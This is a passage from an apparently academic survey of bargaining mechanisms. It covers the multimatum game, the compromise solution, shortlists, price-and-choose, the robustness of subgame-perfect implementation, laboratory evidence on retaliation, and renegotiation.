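Most of the games described so far need lotteries and a disagreement outcome that both players want to avoid. Echenique and Núñez use neither in a game they call the multimatum. The players offer each other sets of outcomes to choose from, and a rule about the size of the sets serves the same purpose as guarantees in other designs.

1. Player 1 offers a set of outcomes.
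2. Player 2 picks an outcome from it, which ends the game, or rejects the set.
3. After a rejection, player 2 offers a set that is at least as large.
4. Player 1 picks an outcome from player 2's set.

The arbitrator announces in advance how to measure size, for example by length if the outcomes are sums of money or by area if they are places on a map. The arbitrator can then enforce the third rule without knowing the players' preferences.

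If player 2's set could be of any size, player 2 would offer only their favourite outcome, and player 1 would have to take it. Under the size rule, player 2 can leave out at most the share of outcomes that player 1 left out. Player 1 would like to withhold everything player 2 wants most, but the more player 1 withholds, the more player 2 can withhold.

### Two players who want opposite things

Suppose that the outcomes are the numbers from 0 to 1, and that player 1 wants the lowest number and player 2 the highest. If player 1 offers every outcome from 0 to s, player 2 can pick s. Player 2 can also reject this set and offer the equally long set from 1 − s to 1, in which case player 1 picks 1 − s. Player 2 chooses whichever is higher, so the outcome is s if s is at least 1/2, and 1 − s otherwise.

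| Player 1 offers 0 to | If player 2 accepts | If player 2 rejects | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 therefore offers everything from 0 to 1/2. Other sets of the same size would not help, because any set of size s contains an outcome of at least s.

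If player 1 makes the best opening offer, player 2 is indifferent between accepting and rejecting, but both choices lead to 1/2. Player 2 therefore cannot use the tie to hurt player 1, as is possible in Miyagawa's game. Small mistakes in the offer also have small effects. For example, offering the outcomes from 0 to 0.45 moves the final outcome by only 0.05.

### The compromise solution

Echenique and Núñez give each outcome a score for each player, which is the share of all outcomes that the player likes no better than that outcome. A score of 0.9 means that the outcome is in the player's top tenth. The compromise solution is the outcome whose lower score is highest. In the example, outcome x scores 1 − x for player 1 and x for player 2, so the compromise is 1/2.

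Their main theorem is that the multimatum fully implements the compromise solution in every regular problem. A problem is regular if, arbitrarily close to any compromise solution, each player can find outcomes they like better. The theorem also assumes that the set of outcomes is connected, that preferences are continuous, and that any set of outcomes a player finds equally good has size zero.

In a regular problem, the compromise gives both players the same score. If one score were lower, a small move in that player's favour would raise it while barely changing the other. The common score is at least 1/2, because otherwise each player would prefer more than half of all outcomes to the compromise, so some outcome would be better for both.

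The proof shows that each player can secure this common score, c. Player 2 can do so whatever player 1 offers. If player 1's set is smaller than c, player 2 can reject it and offer the outcomes that player 1 likes no better than the compromise, trimmed slightly so that player 1 strictly prefers the compromise to the rest. If player 1's set has size c or more, player 2's favourite outcome in it scores at least c, because player 2 likes nothing else in the set better.

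Player 1 can offer every outcome that player 2 likes no better than the compromise, plus one nearby outcome that player 2 likes slightly more. The extra outcome adds nothing to the size of the set. Player 2 either takes it or has to offer a set of size at least c, in which player 1's favourite scores at least c. Player 1 can therefore get c, or come as close to it as they like. Only compromise solutions give both players at least c, so every equilibrium leads to a compromise solution.

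Suppose that player 2's favourite is now 1/2 and that player 2 likes outcomes less the further they are from 1/2. Both scores are then 2/3 at the outcome 1/3, which is the new compromise. Player 1 can offer everything from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1. Player 2 finds 1/3 and 2/3 equally good, but player 1 prefers 1/3, so player 1 adds 0.34 to the offer to keep player 2 from picking 2/3. If player 2 rejected the offer, player 2's best reply would be to offer everything from 1/3 to 1, and player 1 would pick 1/3. Player 2 prefers 0.34 to 1/3 and therefore accepts.

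The change in player 2's favourite only raised 1/2 in player 2's ranking, yet 1/2 stopped being the compromise. The solution is therefore not Maskin monotonic, and no game form can implement it in Nash equilibrium. Echenique and Núñez show more generally that, for outcomes between 0 and 1, dictatorship is the only efficient rule that a game form can implement in Nash equilibrium if small changes in the players' strategies have only small effects on the outcome.

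They also give an example of a problem that is not regular. Player 2 likes 0 best. Player 1 likes 1 best and 1/2 least, but prefers 0 to every other outcome up to 2/3. The compromise is 0, with scores of 2/3 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. Neither player prefers any outcome close to 0 over 0 itself, so the theorem does not apply. Working through the game shows that it still ends at 0.

### What the size measure decides

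The partners have the same utility functions, √x and 1 − x, as the two quarrelling Roman consuls in Echenique and Núñez's opening example. When the outcomes are riskless divisions of the money, player 1's scores are x and player 2's are 1 − x, because both players prefer more to less. Player 1's risk aversion therefore doesn't affect the scores. The multimatum gives each partner half whatever their attitudes to risk, so the arbitrator could simply order an equal split.

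Echenique and Núñez prove that the arbitrator can make any efficient outcome a compromise solution by choosing the size measure, provided that the outcome is neither player's favourite. To give player 1 a third of the money, the arbitrator can assign half of the total size to shares below 1/3 and half to shares above it. But as with a fixed guarantee, the right measure depends on preferences that the arbitrator does not know.

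If the outcomes include lotteries, the players' attitudes to risk affect the compromise. Suppose the arbitrator allows every lottery over three prizes (everything to player 1, everything to player 2, or an equal split) and gives all combinations of probabilities equal weight. The compromise is then an equal split with a probability of about 0.91 and everything to player 2 otherwise. As under the Nash solution, player 1's caution leaves them worse off than an even split would. This compromise is inefficient because a guaranteed share of 0.414 would be just as good for player 1 and would leave player 2 with 0.586 instead of an average of 0.545, but that division is not among the three prizes. Allowing lotteries over all divisions would avoid the inefficiency, but there is no obvious way to measure the size of a set of such lotteries.

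The multimatum is more useful when the players choose something to share. Suppose the partners are looking for a new office, and each cares only about its distance from their favourite spot. The two spots are 10 km apart, with player 1's on the edge of the town and player 2's well inside it. The places player 2 prefers to a given location form a full circle, but those player 1 prefers form only a half-circle, because the other half lies outside the town. The two areas are equal when player 1's distance is √2 times player 2's, so the office ends up 5.86 km from player 1's spot and 4.14 km from player 2's. In the game, player 1 offers every place at least 4.14 km from player 2's favourite spot, plus one place slightly closer.

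If the map extended far enough beyond player 1's spot to complete the circle, the office would move to the midpoint, even though nobody would ever put an office on the added land. Outcomes that the players would never choose can change the result because they count towards size.

Divisions that waste money can have the same effect. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's standard model of fairness, people dislike having less than others (envy) and, usually to a lesser degree, having more (guilt). Echenique and Núñez apply the multimatum to two such players who divide money and may waste some of it. If neither feels guilty enough to give money away to reduce inequality, the one who feels more guilt gets the smaller share. For example, if player 1's guilt parameter is 0.326, player 2's is 0.1, and both have an envy parameter of 0.533, player 1 gets a share of about 0.476. If the arbitrator allowed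 only divisions of the full amount, they would split the money equally, because each still prefers a larger share.

### Limits that Echenique and Núñez acknowledge

Echenique and Núñez say the main shortcoming of their approach is that it is restricted to two players, and they think extending it to more would be difficult. They would also like to derive the size measure from basic principles instead of assuming one. Nobody has yet tested the multimatum in the laboratory, and they note that player 2's feelings about the first offer might affect the reply there.

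The game also has no status quo option. A compromise is at least as good for each player as half of all outcomes, but a player who would rather walk away than accept most outcomes may still prefer to leave. Echenique and Núñez suggest a version in which either player can always choose an outside option, and leave its effects for future work, but one can work them out in the simple case of outcomes between 0 and 1. If player 1 would rather leave than accept anything above 0.3, player 2 has to settle for 0.3, and can get it by adding 0.3 to any counter-offer. If player 1 would leave only above 0.8, the outcome stays at 1/2. As in the breakdown game, the right to leave matters only if the player would get more by leaving than by staying.

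### Vetoes and shortlists

When there are finitely many outcomes, the players can count them instead of measuring size. In *Noncooperative Foundations of the Area Monotonic Solution*, Anbarci (1993) has the players take turns offering outcomes from a list. The other player either accepts the offer or vetoes it, removing it from the list. Disagreement results only if the players veto every outcome.

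Suppose that player 1 ranks three options a, b, c and player 2 ranks them c, b, a. If player 1 offers a, player 2 vetoes it, and b and c remain. If player 2 then offers c, player 1 vetoes it, which leaves b. If player 1 instead offers b first, player 2 accepts, because a veto would lead to a. The outcome is b in both cases. According to Echenique and Núñez, the game always leads to a compromise in the finite sense, but it may take many rounds.

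Like the crossing-off procedure described earlier, this game approaches the Equal Area solution when there are many evenly spread options. The multimatum leads to the same solution if the arbitrator measures size by area in the set of utility pairs. The line from the disagreement point to the chosen point halves the rectangle below and to the left of that point. It therefore halves the whole set if the area to the right of the rectangle, which contains the pairs player 1 prefers, equals the area above it, which contains the pairs player 2 prefers. The two scores are then also equal. Here too, the arbitrator would have to know the players' utilities.

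In *Compromising on compromise rules*, Barberà and Coelho (2022) use shortlists to reach a compromise in a few stages. One side draws up a list of k names and the other picks from it. Some countries appoint Supreme Court justices this way. In Brazil, the Superior Court of Justice fills its vacancies by giving the president a list with two more names than there are vacancies (Barberà and Coelho, 2024, *Mechanisms to Appoint Arbitrator Panels or Sets of Judges by Compromise*).

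The length of the list matters. In the shortlisting procedure of de Clippel and colleagues, one side lists just over half of the candidates and the other picks from the list. Suppose player 1 ranks five candidates a, b, c, d, e and player 2 ranks them c, b, a, d, e. Candidate b, second in both rankings, is the natural compromise. But player 1 can list a, d and e, and player 2 will then pick a. Player 1 can do this because both players rank d and e last, and those two are enough to fill the rest of the list.

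Barberà and Coelho let the parties determine the length themselves. Under one rule, which they credit to Moulin, player 1 names a number k, and player 2 decides who lists k names and who chooses from the list. If k is 4, whoever writes the list leaves out the other's favourite, and the outcome is b. If k is anything else, player 2 can get c, so player 1 names 4. This is the earlier game in which one player names a guarantee and the other chooses a role, with the length of a list in place of a probability. Under another rule, which resembles Moulin's auction, both players submit lists at the same time, and the player with the shorter list chooses from the longer one.

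### Letting the players set prices

If the players can pay each other, they can use prices instead of sizes. In *Price & Choose*, Echenique and Núñez (2024) consider players who value the options in money. Player 1 sets a price for every option, positive or negative, and the prices must add up to zero. Player 2 then chooses an option and pays player 1 its price, or receives money if the price is negative.

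Suppose the partners must choose one of three buyers for their firm, and they value the buyers differently. The table gives their values in thousands of dollars, along with the prices that player 1 sets in equilibrium.

| Buyer | Value to player 1 | Value to player 2 | Sum | Price | Player 1's total | Player 2's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 100 | −30 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 120 | 20 | 70 | 50 |
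| C | 5 | 60 | 65 | 10 | 15 | 50 |

The three buyers are worth 50 to player 2 on average, and the prices add up to zero, so player 2 can always get at least 50. Player 1 sets the prices so that player 2 gets exactly 50 from each buyer. Player 1 keeps the rest of the combined value, which is largest for buyer B. Player 2 is then indifferent among the buyers but must choose B in equilibrium, because otherwise player 1 would gain by lowering B's price by a dollar and raising another's to make B player 2's best choice.

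The game fully implements the set of efficient options, those with the highest total value in money. This is the unnormalized utilitarian solution, which games based on guarantees cannot implement. Unlike the large fines in Moore and Repullo's design, the payments never exceed the differences in how much player 2 values the options. But one player usually has to pay the other in equilibrium, so the players need money besides what they are dividing.

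The first mover has a large advantage. If player 2 set the prices, player 1 would get their own average of 45 and player 2 would get 75. As in the multimatum, irrelevant options also matter. Adding a fourth buyer worth 5 to player 1 and 10 to player 2 would lower player 2's average from 50 to 40, although they would still choose B.

Echenique and Núñez reduce the first-mover advantage by having the players bid for the right to go first. They also extend the game to more players. Each player but the last sets the prices that the next one faces, and the last player chooses the option. Everyone after the first player pays the price that the previous player set for that option. The game still leads to efficient options if the arbitrator caps the prices, the players can opt out, or their utility is not linear in money.

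The number of options can also be infinite. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* applies the game to an insurance syndicate whose members must divide a catastrophic loss that no outsider will cover. The prices for all the possible ways of sharing the loss must average zero under a weighting fixed in advance, instead of adding up to zero.

In one example, three members judge their shares by the expected loss under several stress scenarios, such as a jump in rebuilding costs, and differ in how much variation between scenarios they tolerate. It is best to share the loss in proportion to tolerance, so members with tolerances of 1, 2 and 5 bear 1/8, 1/4 and 5/8 of it. Changing the weighting leaves this division the same but changes the payments, because each member after the first ends up with their average utility under that weighting.

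The paper shows that the game leads to the best allocations even if the members disagree about the probabilities of disasters, provided everyone knows the others' estimates. If they bid for the first move, they also divide equally what they gain over their average utilities.

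## When players doubt, retaliate or renegotiate

The games described so far assume that the partners are certain of each other's preferences, that neither would give up money just to hurt the other, and that both accept whatever follows a rejection. All three assumptions may fail in practice. Even slight doubt about preferences can bring back equilibria that subgame perfection had removed. People in laboratory experiments often reject offers that the theory predicts they will accept, and partners left with nothing after a rejection have good reason to renegotiate.

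### How doubt makes a bluff believable

Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, study players who are almost certain of the facts. In their example, a seller supplies a good that is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. Both can see the quality, but a court cannot. The buyer is supposed to pay the full value, under these rules:

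1. The buyer announces "high" and pays 14, or announces "low".
2. After "low", the seller accepts a price of 10 or challenges.
3. A challenged buyer pays a fine of 9 and may then buy the good for 6. If the buyer does so, the seller receives the fine as well as the price. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

The rules work if the buyer and seller are both certain of the quality. If the good is worth 14, a challenged buyer gains 8 by buying it for 6 and prefers that to a coin toss worth 7. If the good is worth 10, buying it gains only 4, so the buyer prefers the toss, which is then worth 5. The seller therefore challenges a false "low", because doing so brings in 15 instead of 10, but does not challenge an honest one. The buyer foresees this and tells the truth.

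Now suppose that each player sees only a nearly always correct signal of the quality. The two signals differ about one time in a hundred when the quality is low and almost never when it is high. If high and low quality are equally likely, a buyer who sees a high signal is about 99.5 per cent sure that the good is worth 14.

This game has an equilibrium in which the buyer always announces "low", the seller never challenges, and the buyer would refuse the offer of 6 after a challenge. Since the buyer never expects a challenge, the equilibrium does not determine how the buyer should interpret one. The buyer may suppose that only a seller who saw a low signal would challenge by mistake. Differing signals strongly indicate low quality, so the buyer becomes about 99.3 per cent sure that the good is worth 10 and prefers the coin toss. A seller who expects this would lose money by challenging and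 so accepts 10. The buyer therefore pays 10 for a good that is almost certainly worth 14.

If the buyer knew that the good was worth 14, no challenge could change the buyer's mind, and the plan to refuse would not be credible. With any doubt at all, an unexpected challenge can outweigh the buyer's own evidence. The solution concept here, sequential equilibrium, extends subgame perfection to players with private information. It requires beliefs after an unexpected move to be consistent with small mistakes by the other player, but it allows any assumption about which mistakes are more likely. Aghion and colleagues also find that the bad equilibrium passes a standard test for far-fetched beliefs.

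Doubt can destroy the honest equilibrium too. Suppose the buyer's signal is much more accurate than the seller's. If buyers were honest, a seller with a high signal who heard "low" would trust the announcement over their own signal and not challenge it, which would give buyers a reason to lie. Aghion and colleagues show that, whatever rule the general version of this mechanism with fines implements, some form of doubt leaves no equilibrium close to truth-telling, however small the doubt becomes.

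Their main theorem covers other games as well. It says that if a game implements a rule that is not Maskin monotonic, some arbitrarily small doubt gives the game an equilibrium with a wrong outcome. The argument builds on Maskin's proof:

1. Because the rule is not monotonic, the plans that led to some outcome under old preferences are still a Nash equilibrium under new preferences for which the rule no longer picks it.
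2. The game works when players are certain, so these plans must contain a bluff under the new preferences. Under the old preferences, the same threat was a best response.
3. With a little doubt, a player who sees an unexpected move can conclude that the old preferences are the true ones after all, and will then carry out the threat. The other player takes the threat seriously, and the old outcome results.

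### What the partners can be unsure about

The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and relative utilitarian solutions all fail Maskin monotonicity, so the theorem casts doubt on every game that implements them exactly. It assumes that the game has finitely many stages and the players have finitely many strategies, although an extension allows strategies that can be listed one by one. Echenique and Núñez point out that the result does not strictly apply to the multimatum, whose players choose from a continuum of sets. Nor does it strictly apply to games in which the partners may name any division or any probability, or to the breakdown game, which has no last stage.

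An arbitrator should not rely on this exemption. Aghion and colleagues believe that their result holds for arbitrary mechanisms under perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a closely related concept. In practice, the partners would also name amounts in whole cents and probabilities in round percentages, which makes most of these games finite.

A better defence depends on what the players doubt. In the example above, the buyer learns something about their own valuation from the seller's move. That is plausible for a machine whose quality the seller knows well, but player 2 is unlikely to discover their own dislike of risk from an offer by player 1. Eccles and Wegner (2016), in *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, therefore assume that players are certain of their own preferences and have slight doubts only about the other's. They prove that a rule survives such doubts if a game with two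 successive moves can implement it. The second mover learns nothing relevant from the first move and picks the option they prefer, and the first mover is almost sure what that option is.

They illustrate this with a firm that offers a worker a high or a low wage. Some workers prefer even the low wage to their outside option, and others would turn it down. If workers know their own preferences, the firm almost always makes the right offer. But if the firm knows the worker's type and the worker is slightly unsure of it, there is also an equilibrium in which every worker gets the high wage. A worker who unexpectedly received a low offer would take it as a sign of good outside prospects and refuse.

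Games with more than two moves often fail even if everyone knows their own preferences, as in the partners' game of announcement and challenge. Suppose player 2 is risk-neutral, but player 1 would take any claim to be risk-neutral as a cautious player's lie and challenge it. Player 2 would then get the guaranteed 0.55, and does better to claim to be cautious and take 0.589. Since nobody ever claims to be risk-neutral, player 1 never learns that the suspicion was wrong. This equilibrium could not exist if player 1 were certain of player 2's preferences, because player 1 gets nothing from challenging a risk-neutral player.

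The simplest game with two moves, a proposal followed by a fixed guarantee, cannot produce any of the three solutions without the arbitrator's help. *Price & Choose*, in which player 1 prices the options and player 2 picks one, also has two moves, but its prices can be any numbers. Player 1's best prices leave player 2 indifferent among all options, so a small error about player 2's values could lead to the wrong choice. Player 1 can guard against this at little cost. In the earlier example with three buyers for the firm, player 1 can lower the price of buyer B by $2,000 and raise the other two prices by $1,000 each. Player 2 then prefers B by $3,000, and player 1's total falls only from $70,000 to $68,000. Echenique and Núñez extend their result to the case where player 2 may pick any option close to the best and player 1 prepares for the worst of these choices.

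The arbitrator can also accept a small chance of the wrong outcome. In the buyer and seller example, suppose the rules cancel delivery with a probability of 1 per cent. The buyer would pay up to 0.10 to remove this risk if the good is worth 10 and up to 0.14 if it is worth 14, so the buyer would accept an offer to remove it for 0.11 only in the second case. The prescribed outcome now falls in the buyer's ranking when the quality changes, so the rule becomes Maskin monotonic. Aghion and colleagues object that if delivery is cancelled, both players will want to trade anyway.

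### Fear of a wrongful challenge

In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues report an experiment in which students at the University of Melbourne played a version of the buyer and seller's game. The good was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, and the price was half the announced value. If the seller challenged the announcement, the buyer paid a fine of 25 and was then offered the good for slightly more than the announced value. If the buyer accepted, the seller received the fine. If the buyer refused, there was no trade and the seller also paid 25. Sellers in this version could challenge a "high" announcement as well as a "low" one.

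The main sessions had 348 participants, who changed partners every round. They played ten rounds with perfect information and ten in which each player's signal was wrong 5 or 10 per cent of the time.

| Error rate of the signals | Buyers who lied about a high value | Sellers who challenged a lie | Sellers who challenged an honest "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 93.4% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 45.9% | 85.2% | 20.7% |
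| 10% | 52.2% | 88.6% | 18.8% |

The later stages of the game worked almost as the theory predicts. With perfect information, sellers challenged nearly every lie, and buyers caught lying accepted the offer more than 90 per cent of the time. Yet almost a third of buyers with a valuable good lied at the start, and the rate was still about 25 per cent in the last four rounds.

A follow-up experiment paid 90 participants for accurate predictions. Buyers overestimated how often sellers would challenge an honest "high", predicting 30 per cent on average when the true rate was 9 per cent. They underestimated how often sellers would challenge a lie, predicting 59 per cent when the true rate was 85 per cent. An honest buyer earned 35 if the seller did not object and lost 25 after a challenge, while a lying buyer earned 60 without a challenge and 20 with one. At the sellers' true rates, honesty would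 earn about 29.5 on average and lying 26. At the rates buyers expected, honesty would earn only about 17 and lying more than 36.

Even most of the honest buyers believed that lying would be more profitable, so they seem to have told the truth because they preferred to be honest. About a quarter of the buyers lied in each of the last ten rounds, so they never saw how sellers treat an honest "high" and had no chance to correct their beliefs.

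Noise increased lying, and an error rate of only 1 per cent led to about as many lies as one of 5 per cent. This is broadly consistent with the 2012 theorem, but that paper's bad equilibrium, in which sellers never challenge, did not appear. Sellers in the laboratory challenged more than 85 per cent of lies, and buyers who predicted the sellers' behaviour correctly would not have gained by lying.

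Aghion and colleagues then removed the source of the fear by letting sellers challenge only a "low" announcement. In sessions where participants had some practice, lying fell to 7 per cent with perfect signals and 27 per cent with a 10 per cent error rate. This change works when only one player's preferences are in question. The partners' game of announcement and challenge already has this restriction, since player 1 cannot challenge a claim to be cautious.

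Eric Maskin suggested to the experimenters that people who write their own contract would talk about how to play it and so have less to fear. The experimenters agree this deserves a test. An arbitrator could encourage such talk by explaining the rules to both partners together before the first move.

### Refusing out of anger

The Melbourne experiment was designed to make revenge expensive. A buyer caught lying by the seller would have had to give up 60 cents for every dollar they took from the seller. Estimates from data on a related mechanism in Fehr, Powell and Wilkening's *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014) suggest that people will pay between 17 and 46 cents to destroy a dollar belonging to someone who has justifiably challenged them.

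Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, trace the failure of such mechanisms to the large fines meant to make them work, which provoke retaliation against people who use arbitration legitimately. If a challenged buyer refuses the final offer in anger, the seller pays a fine even though the challenge was justified. Sellers who expect this have less reason to challenge, so buyers can lie with less risk.

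By this measure, the partners' game of announcement and challenge is badly designed, even though it has no fines. A cautious player 2 who lies and is challenged should take the certain half over the guarantee of 0.55, which is worth only as much to this player as a certain share of about 0.44. Choosing the guarantee therefore sacrifices the equivalent of 0.06 of the unit to deprive player 1 of 0.5. That is 12 cents per dollar, less than the lowest estimate of what people will pay for revenge. If player 1 expects this, player 1 will not challenge, and the cautious player 2 keeps 2/3. The arbitrator could raise the certain share almost to 0.589 and set the guarantee just above it, but revenge would still require giving up only about 27 cents per dollar.

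In Moulin's auction and the breakdown game, the predicted offer leaves the other player indifferent between accepting and refusing, so that player can retaliate by refusing without lowering their own payoff. Proposers can offer slightly more to break the tie, but they need to know how much more is enough.

In ultimatum game experiments, according to *Gift Exchange and Reciprocity* (1998), responders usually reject positive offers that they consider too low, and proposers, who seem to anticipate this, offer about 40 per cent of the money. All three solutions give player 1 less than that. If player 2 makes the proposal, player 1 may see only a poor offer from the richer partner. The share is low because of a fear of gambling, which player 1 may not consider a good reason.

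One could treat this dislike of unequal shares as part of the preferences that the players know about each other. The theorems would then apply, but only if these fuller preferences satisfy their assumptions. Miyagawa's theorem requires disagreement to be the worst outcome for both players. A player who would rather see the money destroyed than let the other player have all of it violates that assumption.

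### How far people reason backwards

The Melbourne students had little trouble with two steps of backward induction, but longer games are harder. Aghion and colleagues cite an experiment by Martin Sefton and Abdullah Yavas in which mechanisms with 8 and 12 stages did worse than one with 4 stages, although only the longer ones gave players the right incentives. Sefton and Yavas, working with Elena Katok, later concluded that people carry out only a limited number of steps of backward induction.

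In 1989, Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth found that in alternating-offers experiments with a shrinking sum of money, about four fifths of the players who refused an offer and made a counter-offer asked for less money than they had just turned down. Players who cared only about money and looked one step ahead would never do this. The reason could be spite, a taste for more equal shares, or a failure to plan. In any case, refusals are too common for an arbitrator to dismiss as mistakes, and in the breakdown game every refusal puts the whole sum at risk.

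The evidence is more encouraging for short games without fines or lotteries. Echenique and Núñez note that subgame-perfect equilibrium predicted behaviour well in experiments with the shortlisting procedure of de Clippel and colleagues, and a later replication found the same result. Echenique and Núñez also report that Nash equilibrium often predicts badly when people move simultaneously and lotteries are involved, which is a reason for caution about Moulin's auction. Experiments on dividing an object with money payments also show that second movers tend to be adversarial, so a first mover should give them a clear reason to cooperate.

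### Redesigning the games

Designers have responded by including players' likely mistakes and grudges in the theory. Fehr and colleagues add reciprocity, the wish to repay kindness and unkindness, to players' preferences. This explains the retaliation they observed and helped them design a new mechanism that achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency.

In *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work* (2023), Yi-Chun Chen, Richard Holden, Takashi Kunimoto, Yifei Sun and Tom Wilkening design two-stage mechanisms that use some randomness. According to Echenique and Núñez's summary, these achieve full implementation under "initial rationalizability", which assumes that players begin the game expecting each other to be rational but may draw any conclusion after a surprise. The bad equilibria described above depend on players interpreting a surprise in a particular way, so a mechanism that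 works under every interpretation rules them out. In the team's experiments, their mechanism led most people to tell the truth, with or without slight doubt about the facts.

A preference for honesty may also help. Aghion and colleagues cite work by Navin Kartik, Olivier Tercieux and Holden suggesting that simple mechanisms are enough when players are known to prefer honesty. Players then need only two rounds of ruling out strategies that are always worse than some alternative. The behaviour of the honest buyers in Melbourne supports the assumption that players prefer honesty, at least for part of the population.

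These repairs all concern mechanisms that reveal a fact, such as the quality of a good. An arbitrator could use such a mechanism to learn the partners' preferences and then calculate a division. But the experiments tested only the simple case of revealing whether a good is worth 70 or 20, and preferences over gambles are much more complex.

### Talking again after a rejection

The arbitrator's threats work only if the partners cannot undo them. If a rejection leads to disagreement but the money is still available, both partners would gain from dividing it after all. Aghion and colleagues consider renegotiation less of a problem for exact than for approximate implementation, because in the exact case the players would want to renegotiate only after a departure from equilibrium. But the players stay in equilibrium because of what would happen if they departed from it.

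If both partners expect to split the money equally after the arbitrator declares disagreement, Howard's game gives an equal split. Player 1 can open by asking for half and, whatever player 2 replies, can get half either through the rules or through the talks that follow disagreement. Player 2 can also get half by naming a probability of zero, which causes disagreement. Since each can secure half and an equal split is efficient, neither can get more.

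The same is true in the other games. A player in the breakdown game can offer an equal split every time and refuse anything worse, and a player in Moulin's auction can bid zero. In all three games, the partners end up with whatever division they would reach after disagreement, so the arbitrator's rules have no effect. The games produce the Nash division only if the partners would have agreed on it anyway.

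Lotteries cause a similar problem before the draw. A guarantee of 0.5 gives player 2 an even chance of the whole unit, and player 1 gets nothing either way. Both would prefer a division that gives player 2 more than half for certain and player 1 the rest. If player 1 could keep the entire gain from such a deal, the guarantee would still be worth 0.5 to player 2. But if they applied the Nash solution to this new problem, player 2 would get 5/6, and the guarantee would no longer measure utility on a scale that the arbitrator knows.

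Maskin and John Moore's *Implementation and Renegotiation* (1999) analyses such cases. It assumes that players can predict where renegotiation will lead from any outcome, so they judge each threat by that result rather than by what the rules prescribe. If renegotiation always ends in an efficient agreement, every path through the game leads to a point on the Pareto frontier, and in a two-player game one player can then gain only at the other's expense.

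In such a game, taking turns no longer helps the arbitrator. Suppose A and B are Nash equilibria in which nobody acts at random, and player 1 follows the plan from B while player 2 follows the plan from A. Player 1 cannot do better than in A, because otherwise player 1 would have deviated from A. For the same reason, player 2 cannot do better than in B, so player 1 cannot do worse than in B. Player 1 therefore does at least as well in A as in B. Swapping A and B shows the reverse, so both equilibria give player 1 the same utility. Subgame perfection is useful because it removes bad Nash equilibria and keeps good ones, but here none of these equilibria is better than another.

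The arbitrator can prevent renegotiation by using only threats that are already efficient. When two people divide money, giving everything to one of them is efficient, because any change would hurt that person. In Moulin's auction, the arbitrator could therefore replace disagreement with the proposer's favourite outcome. A player who rejects a proposal would get the whole unit with probability equal to the winning bid, and otherwise the proposer would get it. Rejection would still be worth the winning bid to the player who rejects, and the proposer would still prefer agreement, since the frontier lies above the line that such lotteries can reach. In the running example, both players would still bid 0.618 and reach the Kalai–Smorodinsky division. A spiteful rejection would also hurt the proposer less, leaving an expected payoff of 0.382 instead of nothing.

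This version never destroys any money, but the arbitrator must make the draw immediately after a rejection, before the partners can exchange the gamble for a safe division. The partners must also have no way to commit in advance to sharing the winnings. Howard's game and the breakdown game need more, because their threats involve a chance of real disagreement. The arbitrator would have to control the account and be ready to give the money away permanently, for example to a charity both partners have named beforehand.

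Lost time is another loss that renegotiation cannot undo. Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky use this in *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences* (1992), where a buyer and a seller are free to renegotiate. An arbitrator who cannot destroy money can still make the partners wait after a refusal, but the division would then depend on which partner is more impatient, as it does with alternating offers.

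## Does such a game justify the solution it produces?

An arbitrator wants a game that brings about a chosen division, but many of the economists who designed such games wanted to know whether self-interested bargainers would arrive at a given solution, such as Nash's, on their own. Economists call this research the Nash program, after a 1953 article in which Nash derived the same solution from axioms and from a model of negotiation. He wrote that each approach "helps to justify and clarify the other." Serrano compares the program to the search for microfoundations in macroeconomics, which tries to explain the behaviour of whole economies through individual decisions.

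The program is still active. A rough count in a later survey by Serrano (2020) adds up to 69 papers from 2006 to 2020, and more of the new results concern the Nash solution than any other solution.

A game can succeed in the Nash program and still be of little use to an arbitrator, whose rules cannot depend on the players' utilities. Duman and Trockel's exact game for the Nash solution is one example.

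### The umpire's missing information

In Nash's 1953 game, each player simultaneously demands a utility. If the pair of demands is reachable, each gets the utility demanded. Otherwise the result is disagreement.

Suppose both players demand a utility of 0.6. If player 1's utility is √x, the demands require shares of 0.36 and 0.6, which the money covers. If player 1's utility is x, they require shares of 0.6 each, and there is not enough money. The umpire therefore has to know player 1's utility function to tell whether the players have agreed.

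Serrano rewrites the game in physical terms, so that the players demand shares of the money and the umpire only has to add them up. The rewritten game has too many equilibria, because any two demands that add up to exactly 1 are best responses to each other. Nash's remedy was to make the players slightly unsure of what is reachable, which in Serrano's version means they do not know exactly how much money there is.

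Suppose that the balance lies between 0.9 and 1.1, that values near 1 are the most likely, and that the probability falls off evenly on both sides. A player who asks for slightly more gains if the balance covers both demands, but makes it likelier that both get nothing. That added risk is the same for both players, so in equilibrium a small increase in the demand must raise each player's utility by the same percentage. The Nash solution satisfies the same condition. A square root grows half as fast in percentage terms as the share itself, so player 1 demands half as much as player 2. The demands are about 0.305 and 0.611, and they exceed the balance about 1.3 per cent of the time. If the balance lies between 0.99 and 1.01, the demands are 0.330 and 0.660, close to the Nash shares. (Both players could also demand more than the balance could ever be, but such a demand never pays anything.)

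An arbitrator could run this version by keeping the exact balance secret. The version in utilities needs an umpire who knows enough to calculate the Nash solution directly.

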